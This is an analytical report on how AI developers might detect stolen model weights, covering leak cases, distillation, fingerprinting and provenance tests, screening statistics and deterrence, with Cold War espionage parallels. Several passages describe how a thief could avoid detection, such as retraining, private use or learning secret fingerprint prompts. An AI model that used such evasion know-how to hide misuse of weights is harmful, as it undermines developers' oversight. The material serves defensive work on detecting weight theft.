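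Banerjee suggests a better test, in which the developer trains its model, before any theft, to react in an unusual way to a secret passphrase. The developer can later type the passphrase into a suspect service and watch for the reaction. A rival that expects the test may try to train the reaction away. The developer also needs some reason to test that service. The rival could make testing difficult by selling only to government ministries or companies it knows, or by building the stolen model into a larger product, such as a coding assistant, and using it only for the hardest requests.

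Banerjee doubts that selling public access to a stolen model would make money. He argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the state stole an unreleased model, the developer could release the original and charge less for it.

This is plausible for Russia but less so for a large cloud company, which already owns many chips and would avoid the cost of developing a leading model. Banerjee also assumes that the thief and the developer compete for the same customers. American AI companies restrict access from some countries, and the advisory describes how Chinese companies get around the restrictions through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". Customers who use these intermediaries might well prefer to buy from a local company, so a stolen model could earn more than Banerjee assumes.

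### Open publication

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly across the internet. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak when asked about it. A notice from GitHub, a site for sharing code, showed that Meta had asked it to remove a copy. Meta had only just begun to share the files, so the leak must have been discovered within a couple of weeks of the leaker copying them.

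The second leak was a little harder to trace. Around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The post did not name the model's maker, but its instructions for formatting questions matched those of Mistral, a French AI company. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantizing a model means storing its weights as shorter numbers so that it runs on cheaper computers.) Users tested it immediately and found that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests, according to The Decoder.

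Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old version, which Mistral had watermarked so that it could recognise copies. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but did not ask Hugging Face to take the files down.

The lag in the Mistral case could be longer than those few days if it starts when the employee copied the files. Mensch said that the main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, in late September 2023. The employee could have copied the files at any time in the following four months and waited before posting them, so the lag was between a few days and about four months.

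According to Bengio and colleagues, there was still no confirmed public case of weight theft in December 2025. Both leaks happened before then, but they are consistent with that statement if theft means taking files that the developer never agreed to hand over. Meta gave LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral gave its model to a customer. Both leaks apparently began with people who were allowed to have the files but not to pass them on. A broader definition of theft would include the Mistral case, because the customer's employee misused granted access much as an insider at Mistral would have done.

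The leakers posted the files for other people to use, so neither case is a good guide to how soon a quiet theft would be detected.

### A teacher for a new model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival could ask the stolen model millions of questions, save the answers and train a new model on them. The new model would have different weights, and the rival could publish it without showing anyone the stolen file.

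Companies also distil models they can access only as customers, but this leaves records with the developer. Just Security reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory's warning signs for such accounts include constant activity day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

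A stolen copy produces the same training material without any of these signs. At a hypothetical 10,000 tokens a second, the thief's servers would produce a billion tokens in about 28 hours. The agencies advise American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers or secretly switch them to a weaker model, but the developer can do neither to a copy on the thief's own computers. The thief can also read all the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which developers often hide from customers.

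If the new model resembled its own, the developer would most likely suspect ordinary distillation. It could check whether its records contained enough suspicious requests to explain the resemblance. If they didn't, theft of the weights would be a possible but weak explanation. Transfer stations and pools of accounts exist partly to hide where requests come from, so the developer may have missed the suspicious ones.

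### Would a state avoid public use?

Banerjee thinks that a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model or sell public access to it. He argues that the developer could easily recognise its own model, and that the state would suffer diplomatically once the world knew of the theft. AI companies would also tighten their security, which might prevent the state from stealing a later model.

The claim about recognition is reasonable for an unaltered copy, as the quick identification of the Mistral model suggests. It is weaker for a copy that the thief has retrained, and weaker still for a new model that learned from the stolen one.

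The diplomatic consequences may be milder than Banerjee assumes. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on 23 April that the White House had publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the day of the Axios report, and the agencies say that Z.AI, a Chinese company, had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and another American model by mid-2026. If they are right, at least one company was distilling a new American model after the accusation. Governments might react more strongly to the theft of weights, which is more serious than a breach of a service's terms, but a state that expects to deny everything may not be much afraid of an accusation.

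A state's best reason to keep a theft secret is probably that discovery would put later thefts at risk. Its insider at an AI company may be able to copy the next model too, but only while nobody is looking for him. Igor Kurchatov had a similar reason to hide the source of his information from most of the scientists working on the Soviet bomb.

A state that accepted this reasoning would use the weights only for private research, covert operations and distillation. It could do a great deal of harm without the developer noticing, for example by speeding up its own AI programme or attacking foreign computer networks. Publishing the weights might be just as harmful, because anyone could remove the model's safeguards and nobody could recall the files, but the developer would at least know about the theft.

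The argument applies less well to other thieves. A criminal who steals weights may want to sell them quickly. Banerjee also considers activists who would publish a model on principle, though he thinks they are unlikely to succeed. If they did, their thefts would be discovered much sooner than a state's.

### What could expose a careful thief

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. If a newly released model keeps its lead for only about four months, a company that steals it has good reason to start selling it within that time, despite the risk that someone will recognize it. A more patient company could use the stolen model to train a new one and sell that instead, which would bring in money later but with less risk of recognition. A state that wants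 the model for cyberattacks can wait a little longer, since open-weight models trail by 6 to 7 months in that area.

The thief's own people may reveal the theft. Engineers have to install the model and others have to use it, and any of them might later quarrel with an employer, move abroad or boast to a friend. In a hypothetical example, each person who knows about the theft has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others.

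| People who know | Chance that the theft comes out within four months | Within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 18% |
| 200 | 49% | 87% |

A secret that 200 people know therefore has about an even chance of coming out during the four months when the model is most valuable. The real risk could be much lower, because the people who use the model don't have to know where it came from. A manager could rename it and present it as another team's work. Engineers who had used the original might recognise it, but they could also assume their company had distilled it.

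If the thief sells the model, the buyer's staff may also talk. Banerjee suggests another state might pay more than $100 million for a leading model's weights, although he doubts they would be worth that much if open-weight models were only a few months behind.

Foreign intelligence services may also be watching the rival, and could learn of the theft from its messages or a defector, as they did in several of the nuclear cases. The advisory suggests that American agencies know a good deal about Chinese AI companies. It states, for example, that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on data from GPT-4o. Some of this information may come from the American developers' records or from comparing the models' answers, but with those sources it is easier to establish that a company collected data than to identify the model it trained on that data.

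Even a government that learns of a theft may not tell the company, perhaps for fear that the company's reaction would expose the informant. MI5 at first left Melita Norwood alone partly to protect Vasili Mitrokhin. The company's detection lag would then continue after the government knew of the theft.

### Why a sudden improvement is weak evidence

A developer might become suspicious when a rival's model suddenly improves. But as with the nuclear tests, the rival may be better than outsiders thought, and AI companies have more ways to catch up without stealing secrets than nuclear programs did.

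A company that published a stolen frontier model as its own would close the usual gap between open and closed models in a single release. Epoch AI puts that gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Rivals already make jumps of more than half that size. Z.AI gained 5.3 points in three and a half months, from 144.6 with GLM-4.7 in December 2025 to 149.9 with GLM-5.1 in April 2026.

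The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, which is inside that interval. Much of an apparent jump in scores could therefore be measurement error.

Distillation could also explain a real jump. According to the advisory, six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens the time they need to develop a model.

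The advisory's dates and its list of sources cannot both be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The broader accusation is more credible, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported large distillation campaigns earlier in 2026. However, both companies compete with the firms they accused, and the agencies may have relied on their information.

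Open models improved enough in the summer of 2026 that a developer could suspect theft. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) described the previous two months as a breakout period for open models. According to the paper, Z.AI's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. Moonshot AI claimed that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The agencies' explanation is that Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which it could do without a copy of that model's weights.

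The companies' own research also improves their models. Distillation can teach a model to imitate good answers, but the company still has to build and train a model capable of learning from them. An outsider can't easily tell how much of an improvement came from distillation and how much from the company's own research, let alone whether stolen weights also helped.

A calculation with illustrative inputs shows how little a jump should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a developer's analyst starts with a 5 per cent belief that a certain rival has stolen its weights. She expects to see a sudden jump in 50 per cent of thefts and in 25 per cent of other cases. After a jump, the probability of theft is

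(0.05 × 0.50) ÷ (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 9.5 per cent.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 rivals have stolen weights, and 50 of those 100 show a jump. Of the 1,900 rivals that stole nothing, 475 also show a jump. An analyst who accused every rival with a jump would be wrong 475 times out of 525.

The result depends heavily on how often honest rivals show a jump. If distillation were impossible and only 5 per cent of the other cases showed a jump, seeing one would raise the probability of theft to about 34 per cent. Widespread distillation therefore helps a thief even if he never distils anything, because it makes rapid progress look normal. Seeing no jump should reassure the analyst only a little, since it lowers the probability of theft only from 5 to 3.4 per cent. Half of the thefts in the example produce no jump, because a thief may use the model privately or hold back his own releases.

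After a jump, she would need further evidence that is about 9.5 times as likely if a theft occurred as if none did, just to reach even odds. A well-designed test of the rival's model or an informant might provide it.

A jump is more suspicious if the rival matches an unusual ability of a model that the developer has never released. Distillation from a public service cannot explain this, because the rival had no way to send that model questions. Few people outside the developer would know about the ability, though. The developer's staff might notice the match, but they would still have to consider whether the rival had discovered the same method or hired someone who knew it.

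## Can tests prove that a model was built from stolen weights?

A test can show almost conclusively that one model descends from another if the tester can examine the suspect model's weights. The evidence is weaker, though often still good, if the tester can see only the model's answers. Neither kind of test proves theft, because a match looks the same whether the weights came from a thief, a licensed customer or a public download.

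### Independent training as the null hypothesis

A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. Two companies will therefore end up with different weights even if they use the same design and data, whereas someone who starts from a stolen model inherits its weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a hypothesis test. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, the null hypothesis is

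H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂,

which means that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. It holds if the models started from independent random numbers. The tester measures how alike the models are and calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least that much likeness if H₀ is true. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, he rejects the claim of independent training. Otherwise he retains the claim, which doesn't prove it, since a thief may have changed the model too much for the test to work. A distilled model, which contains none of the original's weights, counts as independent under this definition.

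Their main test compares hidden units, the thousands of elements in each layer of a model that each compute one number. The order of the units is arbitrary, but a model built from another's weights normally keeps the same order. The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. Even with only ten units, all ten would line up by chance about once in 3.6 million attempts.

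Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what Llama 2 received. The test's p-values are exact only if nobody has deliberately disguised the suspect model. The researchers offer another version of the test for disguised models, which also works across different designs. Its results are not guaranteed to be exact p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were close to what exact p-values would be.

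Both versions need white-box access, meaning the tester must be able to inspect the weights. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs. Some services also report each token's probability, and researchers call this grey-box access.

### Marks planted before a theft

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a mark in it, such as the secret passphrase that Banerjee suggests. Xu, Han and Xing (2025) describe a less conspicuous mark in *EverTracer*. They trained four open models on 100 ordinary news texts until the models had partly memorised them. To check a suspect model, the tester measures whether the model assigns each text a higher probability than slightly reworded versions of it, and compares the result with that of a model that was never trained on the 100 texts.

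In marked models that nobody had altered, the check recognised 97 to 100 per cent of the planted texts, at a setting that wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of other texts. Because that 5 per cent applies to single texts, an unrelated model would have about five of the 100 planted texts flagged and could hardly be mistaken for a marked one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ATTNDIFF* that adding a mark to a model after a theft cannot protect the copy already taken. If an insider takes an early version before the company has marked it, the owner has to rely on features that any trained model has, marked or not.

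### Comparing the weights layer by layer

One such feature is how widely the weights vary from layer to layer. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, look at four matrices in each layer, called query, key, value and output (Q, K, V and O), which control how the model relates each word to the others. For a matrix of type *M* in layer *l*, they compute the standard deviation of all its numbers:

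σₗ = std(*M*ₗ).

This gives each model one list of standard deviations for each of the four types, with one entry per layer. The method rescales each list to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that only its shape matters, and calculates the correlation between the two models' lists. If one model has more layers, the method first stretches the shorter list by interpolation.

Suppose the Q matrices in a four-layer model have standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04. A suspect model with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02 has a correlation of 1 with the first model, because each value is half as large. Another suspect, with 0.05, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, has a correlation of about −0.3.

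The pattern survived large changes to the models in the examples the researchers checked. It stayed almost identical when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, training it further on new material. It also remained recognisable after Alibaba converted a small Qwen model to a different design. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and even those between closely related models rarely exceeded 0.8. The researchers warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

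A few successful examples are not enough to estimate a detection rate, and twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The interpolation also assumes that the standard deviations change smoothly from layer to layer. If they do, dozens of entries contain much less information than the same number of independent values would, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance.

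### The Pangu dispute

Yoon and colleagues used this method to accuse Huawei publicly. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that only some of its many sub-networks work on each token. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the paper on GitHub. It claimed that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B by "upcycling", which means expanding an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further. Alibaba had already published the Qwen weights, so the accusation was of undisclosed reuse, not theft.

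The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business outlet TMTPost, reported two further details. Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team, and the unnamed author of the post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. (The paper itself lists six authors.)

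Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also said that some of its code followed standard open-source practice and that it had properly licensed and marked all open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. By then the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

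The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which it admitted, but weak evidence about the weights. The correlations are more serious evidence. HonestAGI conceded in *LLM Fingerprint*, a page that answers critics, that some models may overlap in their V and O matrices, the two types with the highest correlations between Pangu and Qwen. Without those two types, the average correlation is still about 0.90, well above the usual range.

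HonestAGI replied that the resemblance extended to several other parts of the model and that so many coincidences were implausible. This would be a strong argument if the coincidences were independent, but a similar design or training method could produce several at once. Pangu also splits text into tokens differently from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced the affected weights with random ones. This is possible, but they offer no evidence.

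The paper justified asking Huawei for an explanation but did not prove its claim. Both sets of weights were public, so a better approach was to run a test with a known false-positive rate, such as the version from Zhu and colleagues that works across designs.

### Questioning a model from outside

A developer that suspects a paid service of running its stolen weights will usually have only black-box access. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built a test for this situation that uses about 300 prompts, each paired with two tokens. Each prompt is an instruction to output a random word, followed by text that a computer has adjusted until the original model is slightly more likely to output one of the two tokens than the other. The difference has to be small because almost any model would share a large one. The adjustment also keeps all other tokens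 unlikely, so that small modifications to the model don't change the result.

The tester sends each prompt to the suspect 100 times and records which token of the pair appears more often as the first word of the answer. If *b*ⱼ is the original's preference on prompt *j* and *b̂*ⱼ the suspect's, the agreement over *n* prompts is

*A* = (number of prompts with *b̂*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ) ÷ *n*.

To decide how much agreement is suspicious, the tester first measures it for models known to be unrelated. If their agreement has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the threshold is μ + *z*σ, where a larger *z* makes the test stricter. For example, a model that agreed at random would match on about 150 of 300 prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.7. With *z* = 3, the tester would flag a suspect that matched on 176 or more.

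Hu and colleagues tried this on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They collected 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantized versions of these models. For each model, they used the versions derived from the other four as unrelated suspects. The ranges below cover the five original models.

| Access | Change to the original | Descendants detected | Unrelated models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
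| Black-box | Further training | 87–96% | 0–1.5% |
| Black-box | Quantization | 81–98% | 0–1.2% |
| Grey-box | Further training | 90–97% | 0–0.6% |
| Grey-box | Quantization | 88–96% | 0–0.5% |

An older method called TRAP did much worse in the same black-box setting. It detected 60 per cent of the fine-tuned descendants of Llama 3 8B and wrongly flagged half of the unrelated models.

Most of the descendants that the new test missed had lost a lot of general ability. Those of one Mistral model scored about 20 per cent lower than the original on standard benchmarks, a loss that a thief who wanted a strong model would be unlikely to accept. But most of these descendants came from ordinary developers with no reason to hide their model's origin. In the researchers' simulations, an opponent who knew the secret prompts could escape detection completely, while one who did not know them almost always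 failed. The owner therefore has to keep the prompts secret, and would be wise to prepare several sets because every test reveals the prompts it uses to the suspect model's operator.

### Newer tests and false matches

Research published in 2026 looks more closely at how often tests flag unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retested several white-box methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Three of the methods, REEF, CREF and AttnDiff, compare the models' internal activity as they process the same texts. At a similarity threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged every unrelated pair as related, CREF flagged 98 per cent and AttnDiff 71 per cent.

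Part of the problem is a statistical bias. The similarity measure behind all three methods, which runs from 0 to 1, gave 0.976 for two sets of random numbers. A known correction reduced this to 0.001. But unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 after the correction, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

Tang and colleagues instead measure how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state. Their test classified all 770 pairs correctly and still worked after fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of a model) and merging several models into one.

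These results conflict with the AttnDiff paper, which reported similarities above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. Tang and colleagues found averages of 0.988 for related models and 0.751 for unrelated ones. The threshold they chose explains part of AttnDiff's poor result, since a stricter one would have cleared more of the unrelated pairs. Each team also had an interest in its own method. The criticism of REEF is better supported, because *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) had separately found that REEF often flags independent models.

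It is also hard to know which models are really related, because publishers label their models' origins themselves and a provenance test is supposed to check those labels. *modelDNA* (2026), which examines only a sample of the weights, uses 15 suspect models whose parentage their publishers have documented elsewhere, and 107 comparisons between unrelated models that are meant to be difficult.

Black-box tests remain less precise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. Across 165 models on commercial services, at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test missed 7.3 per cent of genuine matches and accepted 7.3 per cent of false ones. One model, which the company Writer sells as its own, was statistically indistinguishable from an openly available Qwen model. The paper presents this as an anomaly that may have an innocent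 explanation. Nvidia had documented that one of its models came from Llama, but the test placed it closer to Qwen than to Llama, apparently because heavy further training had erased the signs of its origin.

*TokenPrint* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to identify the exact parent. For five models with a documented origin, it ranked 33 candidates by the similarity of their outputs. The true parent came first once and second in the other four cases, behind a close relative from the same developer. This matters little if an owner only wants to know whether a suspect comes from its family of models, but a lot if the owner has published some members of the family and kept others secret.

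*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding a suspect model's ancestors among many candidates. It repeatedly picks the candidate closest to the suspect until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96 per cent of cases and listed 2.1 candidates on average. The formal guarantee limits the chance of missing a true ancestor, but someone falsely accused of copying needs a limit on the chance of listing a model that is not an ancestor.

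### Screening a thousand models

An owner with no particular suspect might test every model it can find. Suppose that it screens 1,000 unrelated models with a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. It should expect

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false matches,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. With the 7.3 per cent error rate of *One Token Is Enough*, there would be about 73.

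To keep the chance of any false match near 1 per cent, the owner can divide that figure by the number of models tested. For 1,000 models, the threshold for each is 0.001 per cent. This works even if the errors are related, because the chance of at least one false match cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

A stricter threshold will usually miss more real copies. The table adds one real copy to the 1,000 unrelated models, with invented detection rates.

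| False-positive rate per model | Chance of detecting the copy | Expected false matches | Share of expected matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 70% | 0.01 | 99% |

A planted mark can meet the stricter standard fairly easily. The mark in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) is a set of secret prompts with unusual replies. Most unmarked models had well under a 10 per cent chance of giving the planted reply to a prompt. If the chance were exactly 10 per cent, and independent for each of ten prompts, an unrelated model would give seven or more of the planted replies about 0.0009 per cent of the time. In practice the chances may not be independent, because models trained on similar data may give the same odd replies.

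The exact test from Zhu and colleagues can also reach an error rate of 0.001 per cent, because its p-values come from a mathematical argument. Most other methods set their thresholds by testing unrelated models, and there are too few of these to confirm such a low rate. If a test makes no mistakes in *N* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* (with 95 per cent confidence). Tang and colleagues report 672 correct results, so their error rate could be as high as 0.45 per cent. Even that limit is too low, because the pairs they tested come from only seven families of models and so are not independent. Confirming a rate of 0.001 per cent would take about 300,000 independent trials.

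The owner can get around this by first screening with a test that has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, then applying a different test, with a rate of 0.1 per cent, to the ten or so models that match. If the two tests' errors are independent, the combined false-positive rate is 0.001 per cent.

No correction is necessary if other evidence has already singled out one suspect. In the earlier example, the analyst put the chance of theft at 9.5 per cent after a rival's sudden improvement. Suppose the analyst then used a test that detects 90 per cent of models built on stolen weights and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other models. A match would raise the chance of theft to about 90 per cent, assuming that the rival, if it stole the weights, built its new model directly on them.

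### Access, descent and the missing thief

All these tests need a suspect model to examine, and outsiders have none if the thief uses the weights privately. Even when a model is offered as a public service, they can see only its answers. *SELF*, by Zhang, Xu and Zheng, treats results from such black-box tests as grounds for suspicion and proposes that a trusted third party then inspect both sets of weights for a limited time. The third party would also protect the accused, since the researchers found that with some methods an accuser could choose test inputs that make unrelated models look alike. But the inspection could happen only if the suspect model's operator cooperated or obeyed a court order, which an intelligence service would not do.

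A match shows that two models' weights have a common origin, but it doesn't prove theft. Two companies that separately fine-tune the same public model will produce related weights without either copying the other. Many similarity scores are also the same in both directions, so they can't show which model came first.

Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. That match alone would link the model only to Meta, which had published Llama's weights, and not to Mistral or the customer's employee who posted the file.

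The inference of theft is stronger if the owner trained its model from scratch and never gave the weights to anyone outside. A suspect model descended from it was then almost certainly built from a copy taken without permission. The person who took it could still be any engineer with access to the file, or an intruder using an engineer's account.

Tests are also of little use for dating the theft. If the suspect model matches one saved version of the original much better than earlier ones, the thief probably copied the file after that version was saved. The latest possible date is when the suspect model appeared, which may be months or years later. A company can narrow down the source of a leak by giving each outside customer a differently marked copy, but its own engineers normally all work from the same file, so the mark would not show which of them took it.

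## Can identifying the thief years later deter the next one?

A test that traces a rival's model to stolen weights can't show which engineer took the file, but a defector or an old access record may reveal the thief's name years later. Punishing the thief then may discourage other employees from stealing, if they hear about it and believe the same would happen to them, though it doesn't recover the secret.

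Identifying a thief years later can deter another insider only if he expects investigators to identify him and punishment to follow. He must also care about a penalty that may be years away, while the rewards of the theft are immediate.

### The expected penalty

A simple model combines the three premises. Let *p* be the insider's estimate of his chance of punishment, *S* the length of the sentence, *t* the number of years before it begins and *d* a yearly discount factor. The expected penalty is

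*E* = *p* × *S* × *d*ᵗ.

A discount factor of 0.8 means a potential thief treats a penalty one year away as 80 per cent as bad as the same penalty today. The table uses this factor and a 30 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence.

| Years until punishment | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years |
| 5 | 1 year |
| 10 | 4 months |

A five-year lag therefore removes about two-thirds of the threat. This result depends heavily on the insider's patience. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected penalty after a five-year lag is still 2.3 years.

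A long lag can also lower *p*, which is the chance of identification multiplied by the chance of conviction after identification. The 30 per cent in the table could, for example, combine a 60 per cent chance of identification with a 50 per cent chance of conviction. Over five years the company may delete its logs, witnesses may forget and the thief may move abroad. If this reduces *p* to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls from one year to four months.

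In this formula, doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. But a prisoner serves a sentence over many years, and an insider who discounts the future will discount the later years of the sentence too. At a factor of 0.8, ten years in prison weigh as much as

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.5 years,

and twenty years weigh as much as 4.9. Doubling the sentence then adds only 11 per cent to the expected penalty, whereas doubling the chance of punishment still doubles it.

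### Certainty, severity and delay

Research on ordinary crime also finds that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Nagin (2013), found consistent evidence that changes in police presence deter crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises another of his 2013 reviews, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

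In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the claim to the certainty of arrest and describes some of the evidence. In California, where a third conviction for a serious crime carried at least 25 years in prison, people with two such convictions had an arrest rate about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group with one. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Crime among young people in Florida hardly fell after they turned 18, although adult courts punish more heavily. However, in an experiment with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail persuaded many to pay.

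Nagin suggests that arrest deters people partly because of its consequences beyond legal punishment, such as losing a job or friends' respect. These could be severe for an AI engineer, whose career depends on employers trusting him with valuable files. He might fear being named even if he thought a conviction unlikely.

The evidence on delay is weaker. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its certainty and ahead of its severity. Nagin notes that researchers have studied speed much less, and that even in theory its effect is ambiguous because a person may prefer to get a prison sentence over with. An insider who spent five years dreading arrest might consider the delay part of the punishment. The discount factor of 0.8 is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could be above 1 for some people.

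Most of this research concerns gun crime, burglary and similar offences. An engineer planning a theft may assess the risks more carefully than a burglar does. If so, he will consider how closely the company checks copies of its weights. Visible checks are the nearest equivalent of a police patrol and can discourage him without an arrest.

### The case of Theodore Hall

The FBI knew that Theodore Hall had been an atomic spy, but prosecutors never charged him. He arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, aged 18. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, he came to fear what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb. That October he travelled to New York, ostensibly to celebrate his birthday with his family. He and Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, then went looking for a Soviet agent.

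On 12 November the KGB's New York office told Moscow that Hall had handed over a report on the laboratory. The cable, which Benson reproduces, gave Hall's real name, age, university and father's trade, apparently because he did not yet have a cover name. It also named Sax. Later cables called Hall MLAD, Russian for "young one".

The Army's codebreakers identified Hall in 1949, and the FBI began investigating him in April 1950. In March 1951 agents in Chicago questioned him and Sax separately for three hours. Hall said he had never given information to anyone not entitled to it. In February 1952 the FBI stopped tapping the two men's telephones, opening their mail and watching them constantly.

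Hall moved to England in 1962 to do biophysics research at Cambridge. The following year, an MI5 officer suggested that he ease his conscience by confessing, but Hall refused. In 1966, FBI agents questioned Roy Glauber, a physicist who had been Hall's roommate. Hall had told Glauber in 1944 that he had met a Soviet agent, but Glauber denied knowing anything about it.

The public learned Hall's name when the NSA released the cables. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration* reported that Hall, then 70, would neither confirm nor deny that he was MLAD. His lawyer said that being drawn into the controversy would harm Hall's health. (The Nation dates the disclosure to 1995, but Hall turned 70 only in late October of that year, so this release may have come in early 1996.) Hall later admitted what he had done, according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the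 First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. He died in 1999.

### Why Hall stayed free

The FBI did not think it could win a case with the decrypted cables. Alan Belmont, the Bureau's third-ranking official, set out the problems in a February 1956 memorandum, which The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes. He expected defence lawyers to object that the cables were hearsay, because Soviet intelligence officers had written them and courts generally exclude a statement if the defence cannot question the person who made it. The texts were also full of gaps, and the codebreakers warned that they might radically revise almost any translation.

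Belmont added that cover names made it hard to prove who an agent was. The FBI had tentatively matched the cover name ANTENNA to Joseph Weichbrod. He was about the right age, had a communist background, worked for the Army's Signal Corps and had a wife named Ethel. All of this was also true of Julius Rosenberg, the real ANTENNA.

This last problem did not arise with Hall, because the November cable used his real name. The hearsay objection still applied, and so did the need for secrecy, because showing the cable to a jury would have revealed that the government could read Soviet codes.

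The Nation finds this explanation unconvincing because Moscow already knew about the codebreaking from William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked at Arlington Hall. Hatch, a former NSA historian, thinks the Soviet government probably did not know how much the Americans had read, in which case a trial would have revealed more.

The historian Peter Kuznick argues in the same article that prosecutors could have put pressure on Hall without using the cables. They could have charged his wife as a conspirator, as they did Ethel Rosenberg, or charged Hall with lying to the FBI. Neither plan looks promising. Hall married in 1947, more than two years after he gave away the main secrets. Prosecutors would have had to prove he spied in order to convict him of lying about it.

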